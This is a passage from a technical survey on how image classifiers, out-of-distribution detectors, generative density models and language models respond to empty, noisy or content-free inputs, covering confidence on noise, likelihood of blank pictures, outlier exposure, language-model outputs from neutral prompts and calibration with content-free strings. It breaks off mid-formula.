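Each layer multiplies the features φ it receives by its weights W and adds its biases b. After training, the weights respond mainly to a narrow set of patterns that were useful on the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns poorly, so Wφ is small, and it shrinks further from layer to layer. By the end, the output comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input. When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer of a network to zero, the output was close to the constant.

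The biases don't have to take this value. Kang and colleagues proved that in a simplified two-class network, the final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. It matches the constant if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

Networks that predicted a number with an error bar made the error bar wider on unfamiliar inputs. A simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs just shrink the output, would have made it narrower. With ten equally common classes, shrinking the output would look the same as predicting the class frequencies, because scores near zero also give each class 10%.

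Kang and colleagues found exceptions when they slightly altered handwritten digits to mislead a network. The altered digits produced larger features than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Fooling images would probably have the same effect, since a search selects them for high scores.

The other exception involved noise. A network that estimated people's ages from their faces drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but not when they were covered in random specks. Instead, its age estimates rose with the number of specks. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, it was using the specks as evidence of age.

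Most of these test inputs, such as the sketches, were unfamiliar but still had content. The closest to an empty input were CIFAR-10 photographs of cars to which Kang and colleagues added more and more noise. Their charts show the average prediction moving towards an even spread over the ten classes, but the researchers don't report how confident the network was on individual noisy pictures.

### Why both results can hold

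Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give a formula that accommodates both findings. Leaving out the bias, the score of class k is

w_k·z = |w_k| |z| cos θ_k,

where z is the list of features that reaches the last layer, w_k is the list of weights for the class, and θ_k is the angle between them. The length |z| reflects how strongly the input triggers the network's features, and the angle reflects how well their combination matches the class.

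Scaling up an input makes z longer, so the score gaps grow. An unfamiliar picture of normal brightness usually makes z shorter or turns it in an unusual direction, so the gaps tend to shrink. With two classes, a gap of 4 gives 98% confidence. Doubling the length of z raises the gap to 8 and the confidence to 99.97%, while halving it lowers the gap to 2 and the confidence to 88%.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results differently. They point out that softmax probabilities can't grow without limit and that normalisation keeps the features bounded, and they restrict the claim of unlimited growth to networks that can output any number. This is a fair description of their own experiments with x², but it doesn't explain low confidence in a classifier. Hein and colleagues' theorem is about softmax classifiers, whose scores grow without limit even though their probabilities stay below 1.

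Each colour value in a picture must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far a picture can be scaled. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the region where the theorem applies may therefore contain no valid pictures. They measured how much they had to scale up uniform noise before a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid pictures.

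However, models can still be highly confident when all colour values are within the valid range. When Hein and colleagues cut all values above 1 back to 1, on every dataset at least 98.7% of the resulting pictures still got more than 95% confidence. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, this sets about 88% of the colour values to full brightness, so the picture is nearly white with scattered darker or coloured specks. A faulty camera might produce such a picture.

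Pearce and colleagues searched a much smaller set of possible images more thoroughly. They shrank handwritten digits to 9 by 9 pixels, each black or white, which leaves 2⁸¹ possible images, and gave a network about 100 million of these at random. The noise images that the network most confidently classified as a given digit had features resembling that digit, so it was responding to something digit-like even in noise. But the test only shows which noise images ranked highest, and a typical one could still have received fairly high confidence.

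### Measured confidence on noise

What happens on ordinary noise has to be measured. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training pictures and half from random values, then blurred them all and stretched the contrast. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, tested more recent standard networks, including on uniform noise. The table gives the average confidence in both studies:

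| Training data | Test images (2018) | Blurred noise (2018) | Test images (2026) | Uniform noise (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 99.5% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 98.4% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 83.0% | 74.8% |

Confidence was lower on noise than on test images in every case, as Kang and colleagues' result would suggest, but it was usually far above the constant. Complete reversion to the constant would have given a confidence of 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100, because the classes in each dataset are equally common.

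The averages also don't show that the confidence scores for photographs and noise overlap considerably. Hein and colleagues set a confidence threshold that 95% of CIFAR-10 test photographs passed, and 81.8% of the noise images also passed it.

The type of noise also matters. On another type that Tang and colleagues tested, the MNIST network's average confidence was 11%, close to the minimum of 10%, while the CIFAR-100 network's was 92.2%, higher than its average on real test photographs. In Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier experiment, an MNIST network had an average confidence above 90% on noise. Even for MNIST, then, confidence varies widely with the network and the noise, so a single test with one kind of noise is a poor guide to the results of other tests.

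### Why calibration does not carry over

A classifier can be well calibrated on its test data and still have any confidence at all on noise. The standard measure is expected calibration error, which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, define as

ECE = Σ (n_s / N) |acc_s − conf_s|.

To calculate the error, one sorts N predictions into groups by confidence. Group s contains n_s predictions, of which a share acc_s are right, and their average confidence is conf_s. The error is the average gap between acc_s and conf_s, weighted by group size.

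Every term in this sum comes from the test set. Suppose two networks give identical predictions on all the photographs in it, but one has 10% confidence on static and the other 99%. If the test set contains no static, their calibration errors are equal. Adding 100 static images to 10,000 photographs could raise the second network's error by only about one percentage point, even though it would give a wrong answer with 99% confidence on every one of them.

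Temperature scaling has the same limitation, since engineers choose the temperature to fit a set of ordinary examples. Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling and other methods on photographs with 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undistorted and slightly distorted photographs, but the error grew considerably as the distortions became stronger. Most of the methods also gave confident predictions when a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters from the notMNIST collection.

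*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the subject, reaches the same conclusion about any data far from the training data. Newer image models behave differently on distorted photographs, however. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that they tend to be underconfident on familiar data and that their calibration improves when the data shifts. Adjusting their confidence after training helped on familiar data but became counterproductive under extreme shifts. These results are encouraging for unusual photographs, which still have correct labels, but they don't show how the same models respond to static.

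### What confidence would be right?

Hein and colleagues want a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when an input is far from its training data. An even spread favours no class and gives the lowest top confidence that a softmax allows, so a simple threshold can detect such inputs. But the probability each kind of thing receives depends on how the designers chose the labels. If they replace "dog" with ten breeds and leave "cat" as it is, an even spread makes dogs ten times as likely as cats for the same input.

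The class frequencies avoid this problem, since dividing a class into breeds also divides its share of the examples. They also suit an empty input that stands for a real case, such as the missing X-ray. They are then perfectly calibrated if they match the class frequencies among the cases the classifier is given, though Ovadia and colleagues note that such predictions are uninformative.

This option is risky when one class is very common. If 95% of the training scans are normal, the classifier will label a blank scan "normal" with 95% confidence, and a doctor will have no reason to suspect an error. Rocha and colleagues similarly argue that when a network falls back on an average value, its answer looks plausible and so arouses less suspicion than an absurd one would.

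For static that does not correspond to any real case, neither set of probabilities is really right. If every label counts as wrong, the calibrated confidence would be 0%, but a ten-class softmax always gives its top class at least 10%.

When an input is unfamiliar, not answering is better than answering with low confidence. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the label differs from unfamiliarity of the input. A classifier of cats and dogs may give 50% to each because a photograph is blurry or because it shows static. A second look might help only with the blurry photograph, because the static contains no animal.

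Kang and colleagues show that a drift towards the constant can itself lead a network to abstain. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action on CIFAR-10: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For a network that ignores its input, naming any class has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is best. The network abstained more often as they added noise to the images. Across four datasets, an ordinary classifier with the option to abstain almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

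With ten equally common classes, the penalty for a wrong answer must exceed about 0.11 for abstaining to beat a blind guess. With a smaller penalty, the same drift towards the constant would lead the network to name a class for static. Even a large penalty leads the network to abstain only if the noise pushes it towards its constant, which the specks on the faces did not do.

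## Detectors of unfamiliar input

Few classifiers learn to abstain, so engineers often add a detector. It computes a separate score for each input, and the system withholds the classifier's label if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Researchers have mostly built detectors to find out-of-distribution inputs. If they test noise or blank pictures at all, they usually treat these as more examples of unfamiliar pictures.

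### Scores from the classifier

The simplest score is confidence itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability,

MSP(x) = max(p₁, …, p_K),

where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the K classes. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

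Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can have a high AUROC even when confidence is far too high. A network trained on MNIST had an average confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise, whose pixel values come from a bell curve. The AUROC was still 90%, because confidence on real digits was usually even higher. A rule that rejected everything below 50% confidence would have let most of this noise through, so engineers have to set the threshold from scores on real inputs.

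A detector with a good AUROC can still produce many false abstentions. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold so that 95% of valid pictures pass, and one picture in 1,000 is blank. Out of 100,000 pictures, the detector will reject 4,995 valid ones and at most 100 blank ones, so at least 98% of its rejections are mistakes.

Confidence also leaves out some of what the network computes. For example, class scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the same top probability, 79%, as scores of −98, −100 and −100. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

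E(x) = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)),

where z₁ to z_K are the class scores. They call this the energy, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. The first set of scores has an energy of −2.24 and the second has 97.76. The logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the highest class score, so confidence is what remains of the energy after the level has cancelled out. In a real case, a CIFAR-10 network was 100% confident about one of its own test photographs and 99% confident about a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

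Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 test photographs passed, then tested six collections of other pictures. On average, 51% of these pictures passed when the score was confidence and 33% when it was energy. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the averages were 80% and 74%. The collections included textures, house numbers and scenes, but no noise or blank pictures.

The training loss depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same number to every score of an input changes its energy but not the loss. Training therefore does not fix the level of the energy, although Liu and colleagues argue that energy tracks how common an input is because training pushes down the energy of training examples. Energy may work in practice because, as Kang and colleagues found, unfamiliar pictures tend to trigger a network's features only weakly. An input that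 triggers them strongly, such as noise scaled up far enough, may get a very low energy and pass as highly familiar.

Confidence scores fail to detect fooling images almost by definition, because these images are selected for high confidence. *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that two detectors based on class probabilities accepted most of a set of evolved images. The search that produced the images had kept only those with at least 99.9% confidence.

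### Why blank pictures get high likelihood

Another approach does without labels. A density model learns how probable different pictures are, and the detector rejects improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, an image generator that can also compute the likelihood of any given picture. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a more probable picture:

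| Pictures | Bits per colour value |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training photographs | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Uniform grey | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

Glow assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which it had never received, than to the photographs it was trained on. The difference was about one bit per colour value, and each picture has 3,072 colour values, so it amounts to a factor of roughly 2^3,060 for a whole picture. Uniform grey had the highest likelihood of all. A detector that rejects improbable pictures would therefore reject noise but accept a grey square more readily than a photograph.

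Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal between other pairs of datasets and with two other kinds of density model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, the effect runs in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

Serrà and colleagues' Glow model, also trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 100% on noise but 2.4% on single-colour pictures, so it ranked a single-colour picture as more familiar than a photograph about 98 times in 100. Even noise does not always get a low likelihood. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports that a PixelCNN++ model had an AUROC of 100% on Gaussian noise but 44.2%, slightly worse than guessing, on noise in which every colour value is either the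 lowest or the highest possible.

The easiest way to see why smooth pictures score well is to consider a model that predicts one pixel at a time. The likelihood of a picture is the product of the probabilities of its pixels, each given the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the model learns to predict that each pixel will resemble those around it. In a blank picture, this prediction is right at every pixel. Serrà and colleagues averaged noise over larger and larger blocks until each picture was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at each step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between a picture's likelihood and its size after ordinary file compression was stronger than −0.9, so the likelihood mostly measured how simple the picture was.

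Nalisnick and colleagues gave a more mathematical explanation. If two datasets have the same average picture x₀, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is approximately

½ Tr[H (Σ_other − Σ_train)],

where each Σ describes how widely a dataset spreads around x₀, H describes how the log-likelihood curves there, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. For a simplified version of Glow, they showed that the curve bends downwards, so the dataset with less spread gets the higher likelihood. House numbers have nearly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. Copies of one grey picture do not vary at all. As the formula predicts, moving the pixels of photographs towards grey raised their likelihood.

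A good model can give a grey square high likelihood. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but practically every real sequence has about 600 heads. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* with a bell curve over all possible pictures, centred on uniform grey. Grey has the highest density, but pictures drawn at random from the curve lie about √d standard deviations away from it, where d is the number of colour values in a picture. With 3,072 values, that is about 55 standard deviations, and none of the pictures look grey. Similarly, a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, gave its highest density to an all-black picture but never generated one.

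### Corrections to likelihood

If likelihood can be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low, a detector should check both. Nalisnick and colleagues take a batch of M inputs and reject it if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ | > ε,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training set, and held-out familiar pictures determine the tolerance ε. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten, and wrongly rejected about 1% of familiar batches.

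A test that needs a batch of pictures is of little help to a user who uploads one blank scan, although the likelihood of uniform grey is so far from the average for photographs that a single picture might be enough. The test also misses any picture whose likelihood is close to that average. It caught only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 photographs. When Glow was trained on portraits of celebrities, CIFAR-10 photographs had almost the same likelihoods as the portraits, so no threshold could separate them. The test might also miss noise averaged over blocks of some intermediate size, because that noise could have the same likelihood as a photograph.

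A second correction, from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), subtracts a background model's log-likelihood from the main model's. The background model captures the backgrounds of pictures but not their subjects. For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on handwritten digits, this raised AUROC from 9.1% to 99.6%. However, *Resultant* (2024) shows that the likelihood ratio improves on likelihood alone only if the background model gives unfamiliar pictures a higher average likelihood than familiar ones.

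Serrà and colleagues used a file compressor as the second model:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where both terms are in bits per colour value and L is the size of the compressed file. A high S suggests an unfamiliar input. A blank picture needs few bits under Glow, but even fewer as a compressed file, so the unfair advantage disappears. AUROC rose from 2.4% to 100% on single-colour pictures and from 8.3% to 95% on house numbers, and remained at 100% on noise. On CIFAR-100 photographs it rose only from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow and from 52.6% to 53.5% with PixelCNN++. The method is therefore excellent at finding the emptiest pictures and poor at finding photographs of new things.

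Corrections that compare two models depend on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes these corrections as ratios between an input's likelihood under the training data and its likelihood under an assumed distribution of outliers. Using a compressor as the second model assumes that simple files are common among outliers, which suits blank pictures well.

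The problem persists in newer image generators. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that a picture's complexity strongly affects likelihoods from diffusion models too, and again corrects for it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) runs a generator backwards to turn a picture into noise, then tests whether the result looks like Gaussian noise. Large patches of plain background remain visible in the result, even when the picture is of a familiar kind. The test may therefore flag an ordinary photograph with a lot of empty sky as unfamiliar.

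### Training on outliers

Engineers can also train the classifier on examples it should not label, instead of computing a score after training. The obvious method is to add a class for these examples, called a background or reject class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on MNIST with fooling images, and it failed. Hendrycks and colleagues tried it with a much broader set of outliers, but it worked less well than keeping the original classes and lowering the classifier's confidence on the outliers.

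Their method, Outlier Exposure, minimises

−log p_y(x) + λ · H(U; p(x′)).

The first term is the usual loss for a training picture x with label y. The second term, weighted by λ, applies to an outlier x′ and is smallest when the classifier assigns equal probability to every class. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from a huge collection of small web images, from which the researchers had removed the CIFAR pictures. Average AUROC on kinds of outlier not used in training rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, with little effect on accuracy. AUROC on noise made only of extreme values rose from 79.9% to 99.8%, although the web images were photographs, not noise.

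Results were worse for a classifier of 200 classes from Tiny ImageNet. After training on outliers, AUROC was 99.8% for house numbers but 76.5% for Gaussian noise and 65.1% for noise of extreme values. This was partly because the score used only the probability of the top class. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead measured how evenly the classifier spread its probability over all the classes, AUROC on Gaussian noise rose to 97.1%.

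They also rescaled confidence, because a softmax over K classes always gives its top class a probability p of at least 1/K, or 10% for ten classes. The rescaled value is (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which is zero when the probabilities are evenly spread. This improved calibration on a test set that was half outliers, where any label for an outlier counted as wrong.

Hein and colleagues used noise as the outliers, which is closer to the problem of empty inputs. In their first method, half of each training batch consisted of blurred noise, and the network learned to spread its probability evenly on it. In their second, a search first altered each noise image, by up to 0.3 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, to find a nearby version with high confidence. The network then trained on that version. The table shows average confidence for CIFAR-10 networks:

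| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training a network on noise reduced its confidence on the same kind of noise to the minimum without harming accuracy. But a small alteration to the noise restored nearly all the confidence, unless the network had trained on such alterations. Neither kind of training affected confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs. Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts high confidence when inputs are scaled up far enough, and even training on altered noise only increases the scaling needed. The median scaling factor at which the network became 99.9% confident on noise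 was 45.3 instead of 8.1.

A classifier trained to reject one kind of noise may not reject another, because the training rewards any feature that separates the chosen outliers from the photographs. If all the outliers are grainy, the classifier can rely on graininess alone, and could then miss a blank picture. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this when they made outliers by adding noise to photographs. The classifier quickly memorised the pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. Using more varied outliers helped more. When they used CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved as they increased the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30, then levelled off.

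Whether a detector catches a blank picture can depend on the picture's colour. *In or Out?* (2023) tests detectors for ImageNet classifiers on 17 kinds of simple artificial picture. Some detectors caught most single-colour pictures but failed completely on black ones, the kind a covered lens or failed camera is most likely to produce.

### Unfamiliar or empty

Detectors conflate whether an input is unlike the training data with whether it contains anything relevant. Suppose a classifier names the animal in each picture from a motion-triggered camera in a forest. The wind often triggers the camera, so the training set includes many pictures of an empty clearing. A new picture of the empty clearing would then resemble the training data even though it contains no animal.

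| | Shows an animal | Shows no animal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A deer | The empty clearing |
| Unfamiliar | A species new to the forest | Static from a broken sensor |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar input would accept the top row and reject the bottom one. It would therefore withhold the picture of the new species, which has content and may be the most interesting picture of the year, and pass on the picture of the clearing for labelling. Similarly, Serrà and colleagues' score detects blank pictures well after training on photographs, but it would probably accept blank pages if the training data had included many of them, because the model would have learned to encode them in few bits.

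Li and colleagues argue that many detectors do not test whether an input is unfamiliar. Some measure uncertainty about the label. Others use the classifier's features to measure how far an input is from the training data. The classifier learned those features to tell its own classes apart, so an unfamiliar object may look close to a familiar one. They found that larger models, more data and Outlier Exposure do not solve this problem. Density models do not rely on labels but have other limitations.

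Recent benchmarks include empty pictures. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, adds 25 kinds of artificial picture, including black, white, stripes and several types of noise. Its summary figures average over four categories of unfamiliar input, including the artificial pictures. If every kind has equal weight within its category, a detector that accepted every black picture would add only one percentage point to its average error. *In or Out?* avoids hiding such failures by leaving its artificial pictures out of the average. It counts a detector as failing a test if it accepts more than 10% of the pictures, and reports the number of failures separately.

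*Halt the Hallucination* (2026) comes closer to separating the two questions, because it treats damage to the signal separately from unfamiliar subject matter. Its tests add dead pixels, stripes, fog, darkness and transmission errors to CIFAR-100 photographs, and its detector outperformed all those it was compared with. But a damaged photograph can still have content, such as a car that is recognisable through fog.

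A direct check for blank pictures is easy to build and needs no training data. A single-colour picture compresses to a very small file, and uniform noise barely compresses, so a program could flag both extremes by file size. It would also flag a scanned page with one faint word in the corner, even though that word might be the answer. And a score that depends only on the picture cannot show whether the picture has the information needed to answer a particular question. A sharp photograph of a kitchen would get the same score whether the question was about the colour of the cupboards, which it shows, or about whether someone's wrist is broken, which it doesn't.

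## What language models write from empty or neutral prompts

Researchers have to study a language model's default response to an empty input by sampling, because it covers every text the model could write, whereas a classifier's is a short list of label probabilities. They give the model an empty or nearly empty prompt many times and count how often different outputs appear.

### Writing from a start marker

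Engineers usually join the training documents into long sequences, with a special token marking where each document starts. The model learns to predict what follows this token as it does for any other. If 2% of the training documents begin with "import", as many Python programs do, the prediction that minimises the training loss gives "import" a probability of 2%.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it. Drawing one token at a time is therefore equivalent to drawing a whole text, as *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) notes. For example, if 2% of training documents begin with "import" and half of those continue with "numpy", a perfectly trained model will start 1% of its samples with "import numpy", the same share as in the training documents. A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, should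 thus begin its samples roughly as its training documents begin.

This holds only if the software uses the model's own probabilities, and most software changes them. The temperature setting divides the model's scores before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. The top-p setting keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest.

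At temperature 0, a model writes the same text every time. In informal trials in 2023, several OpenAI models given the marker began with nearly the same Java program. In 2024, the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question, while a base model from the French company Mistral wrote a list of things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. These texts may not be typical of the training data, just as a coin biased toward heads rarely lands heads on every one of many flips, even though that is the most likely sequence. The arithmetic question suggests that Llama 3's training data included such exercises, but it doesn't show how many.

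Even at higher temperatures, samples are less varied than the training data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares real text with text from three families of openly available models. The models received the first 8, 16 or 32 tokens of a real text and wrote the next 16 to 64. The real continuations were more diverse in every comparison, under all three sampling methods tested.

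### Thirty-six neutral openings

For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 texts from 16 models, none of them base models. The models came from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama, and DeepSeek and Qwen from China.

Each text started from one of 36 prompts that named no topic. The prompts came in six styles, with six examples of each: conversational openings ("Actually,"), calls to reason ("Let's break this down."), statements ("I want to talk about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?"), openings of research papers ("This article presents") and bare punctuation.

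Chat services normally wrap a user's message in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark whose turn it is. When the models received a prompt such as "Let's think step by step." in a template, they often asked what the user wanted to think about. Kwon and Zou therefore left the template out, so that the models would continue the prompt like any other text. The template also made answers more alike. When Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, the answers with a template were mostly about rivers and weavers. Without one, the answers also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

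Kwon and Zou used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, and capped each text at 4,096 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B then labelled the texts by topic. Because it was also one of the models studied, they had a Claude model and a Gemini model relabel about an eighth of the texts. Each pair of labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of these texts. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring topics, such as medicine and biology. The main differences between the model families remained.

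The texts covered well over 100 topics, including law, cooking and archaeology, but in different proportions for each family:

| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's outputs, and mathematics made up 24.6%. When the models wrote about programming, GPT-OSS focused mostly on designing algorithms, Llama and Qwen on Python, and DeepSeek on Fortran, a much older language. Llama's most frequent topic was literature, at 9.1%, followed by psychology and philosophy. Qwen wrote many multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that its training data included a lot of exams. DeepSeek wrote more religious texts than the other models,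 but they made up less than one in twenty of its outputs.

These habits are regular enough to help identify a model. A simple classifier could identify the model's family from a single text 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time.

Some texts got stuck in a loop. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. Overall, 6.8% of texts were degenerate, and the rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Each repetition makes another one more likely, and over 96% of the loops continued until the length limit.

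The models also repeated different things. GPT-OSS often repeated the marks that open and close code blocks. Polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in more than a quarter of the degenerate texts from both GPT-OSS and Qwen. Some of Llama's loops contained links to social media accounts. Most of these links didn't work, but one text included working links to a person's Facebook and Instagram pages, so a nearly empty prompt can bring out private details.

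### Requests that no user made

Restoring only part of the chat template changes what models write. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama 3 chat models only the tokens that open a user's turn. In the models' training as assistants, a request had always followed these tokens, so the models wrote one. The researchers then put each request into a complete template to get a reply, and collected 4 million requests with replies.

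Over half of the requests from the larger model were for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Xu and colleagues consider this mix similar to what real users ask for. They also trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on the requests and replies, and it performed about as well on some tasks as Meta's chat version, which was trained on more than 10 million examples.

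Developers often leave the user's words out of the loss when they train an assistant, so the model is trained only to predict replies. Xu and colleagues report that the method produces good requests even from models trained this way. They suggest that these models still implicitly memorise what requests look like. Alternatively, a model may learn how people phrase requests during pretraining, and the reply training may only teach it where a request belongs.

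A chat model's default behavior depends on how its input is formatted. It continues the bare text "Actually," as a document, and it writes a user's request if given only the tokens that open a user's turn. When a vague message arrives in a complete chat template, the model often asks for clarification.

### Dividing out the default

When a language model has to choose between a few labels, its default is short enough to write down, and this makes it possible to correct for it. Zhao and colleagues' "N/A" test, in which GPT-3 leaned towards "Positive", was the first step of such a method. They replace the real input with a string that has no content, record the probability d_k of each label k, and use these values to adjust the probabilities p_k for real inputs:

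q_k = (p_k / d_k) / (p₁ / d₁ + … + p_K / d_K).

Suppose a model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.8 and "negative" 0.2 when the input is "N/A", and 0.7 and 0.3 when the input is a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 for positive and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for negative. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.37 and 0.63, so the label changes from positive to negative. The model gave "positive" a lower probability for the review than for "N/A", so the method treats the review as evidence for "negative".

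With two labels, the method moves the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to the default, which is 0.8 here. This makes the answers worse if most reviews are positive.

Zhao and colleagues traced the defaults to several causes. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the prompt's examples, and especially the label of the last example. When a negative example followed three positive ones, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. It also favoured common words. In a test with equal numbers of texts from 14 categories, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

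The correction helped most when the prompt contained few or no examples. With no examples, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics from 43.9% to 73.9%. With eight examples, it slightly lowered the model's accuracy on film reviews, from 95.6% to 95.3%.

The choice of empty string made a difference too. Zhao and colleagues give these accuracies:

| String used for the correction | Film reviews | News topics |
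|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |

Every string helped, but "abc" worked better than "N/A" for film reviews and worse for news. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the defaults from three strings, which reduces the influence of any one string.

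*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* reports a much larger difference between strings. When asked to label tweets as hateful or neutral, GPT-J favored neither label if given random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 if given random words from the tweets, even though the two classes were nearly balanced. On three tweet tasks with no examples in the prompt, using content-free strings to correct GPT-3's label bias lowered its average score from 51.5 to 36.2 out of 100, while using random words from the tweets raised it to 61.4.

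A random mix of words from all the tweets doesn't indicate whether any particular tweet is hateful, but it shows the model what kind of text it is dealing with. "N/A" indicates neither. The random words therefore measure the model's default for tweets of this kind, while "N/A" measures its default for no text at all.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) puts the various corrections into one formula. Each predicts "positive" if

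log(p_pos / p_neg) > c,

and they differ only in the reference point c. In the example above, the review scores log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and "N/A" sets c at log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. *Batch Calibration* uses no empty input at all and takes the average over a batch of real inputs. This avoids the problem of finding a neutral string, but if most of the inputs in the batch really are positive, it will remove part of a correct tendency.

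Correcting with an empty string can also create a bias that was not there before. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested Zhao and colleagues' method on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. On four sets of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose by 6.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On four sets of exam questions with options A to D, it fell by 9.5 to 14 points. They measured bias as

½ Σ |g_k − m_k|,

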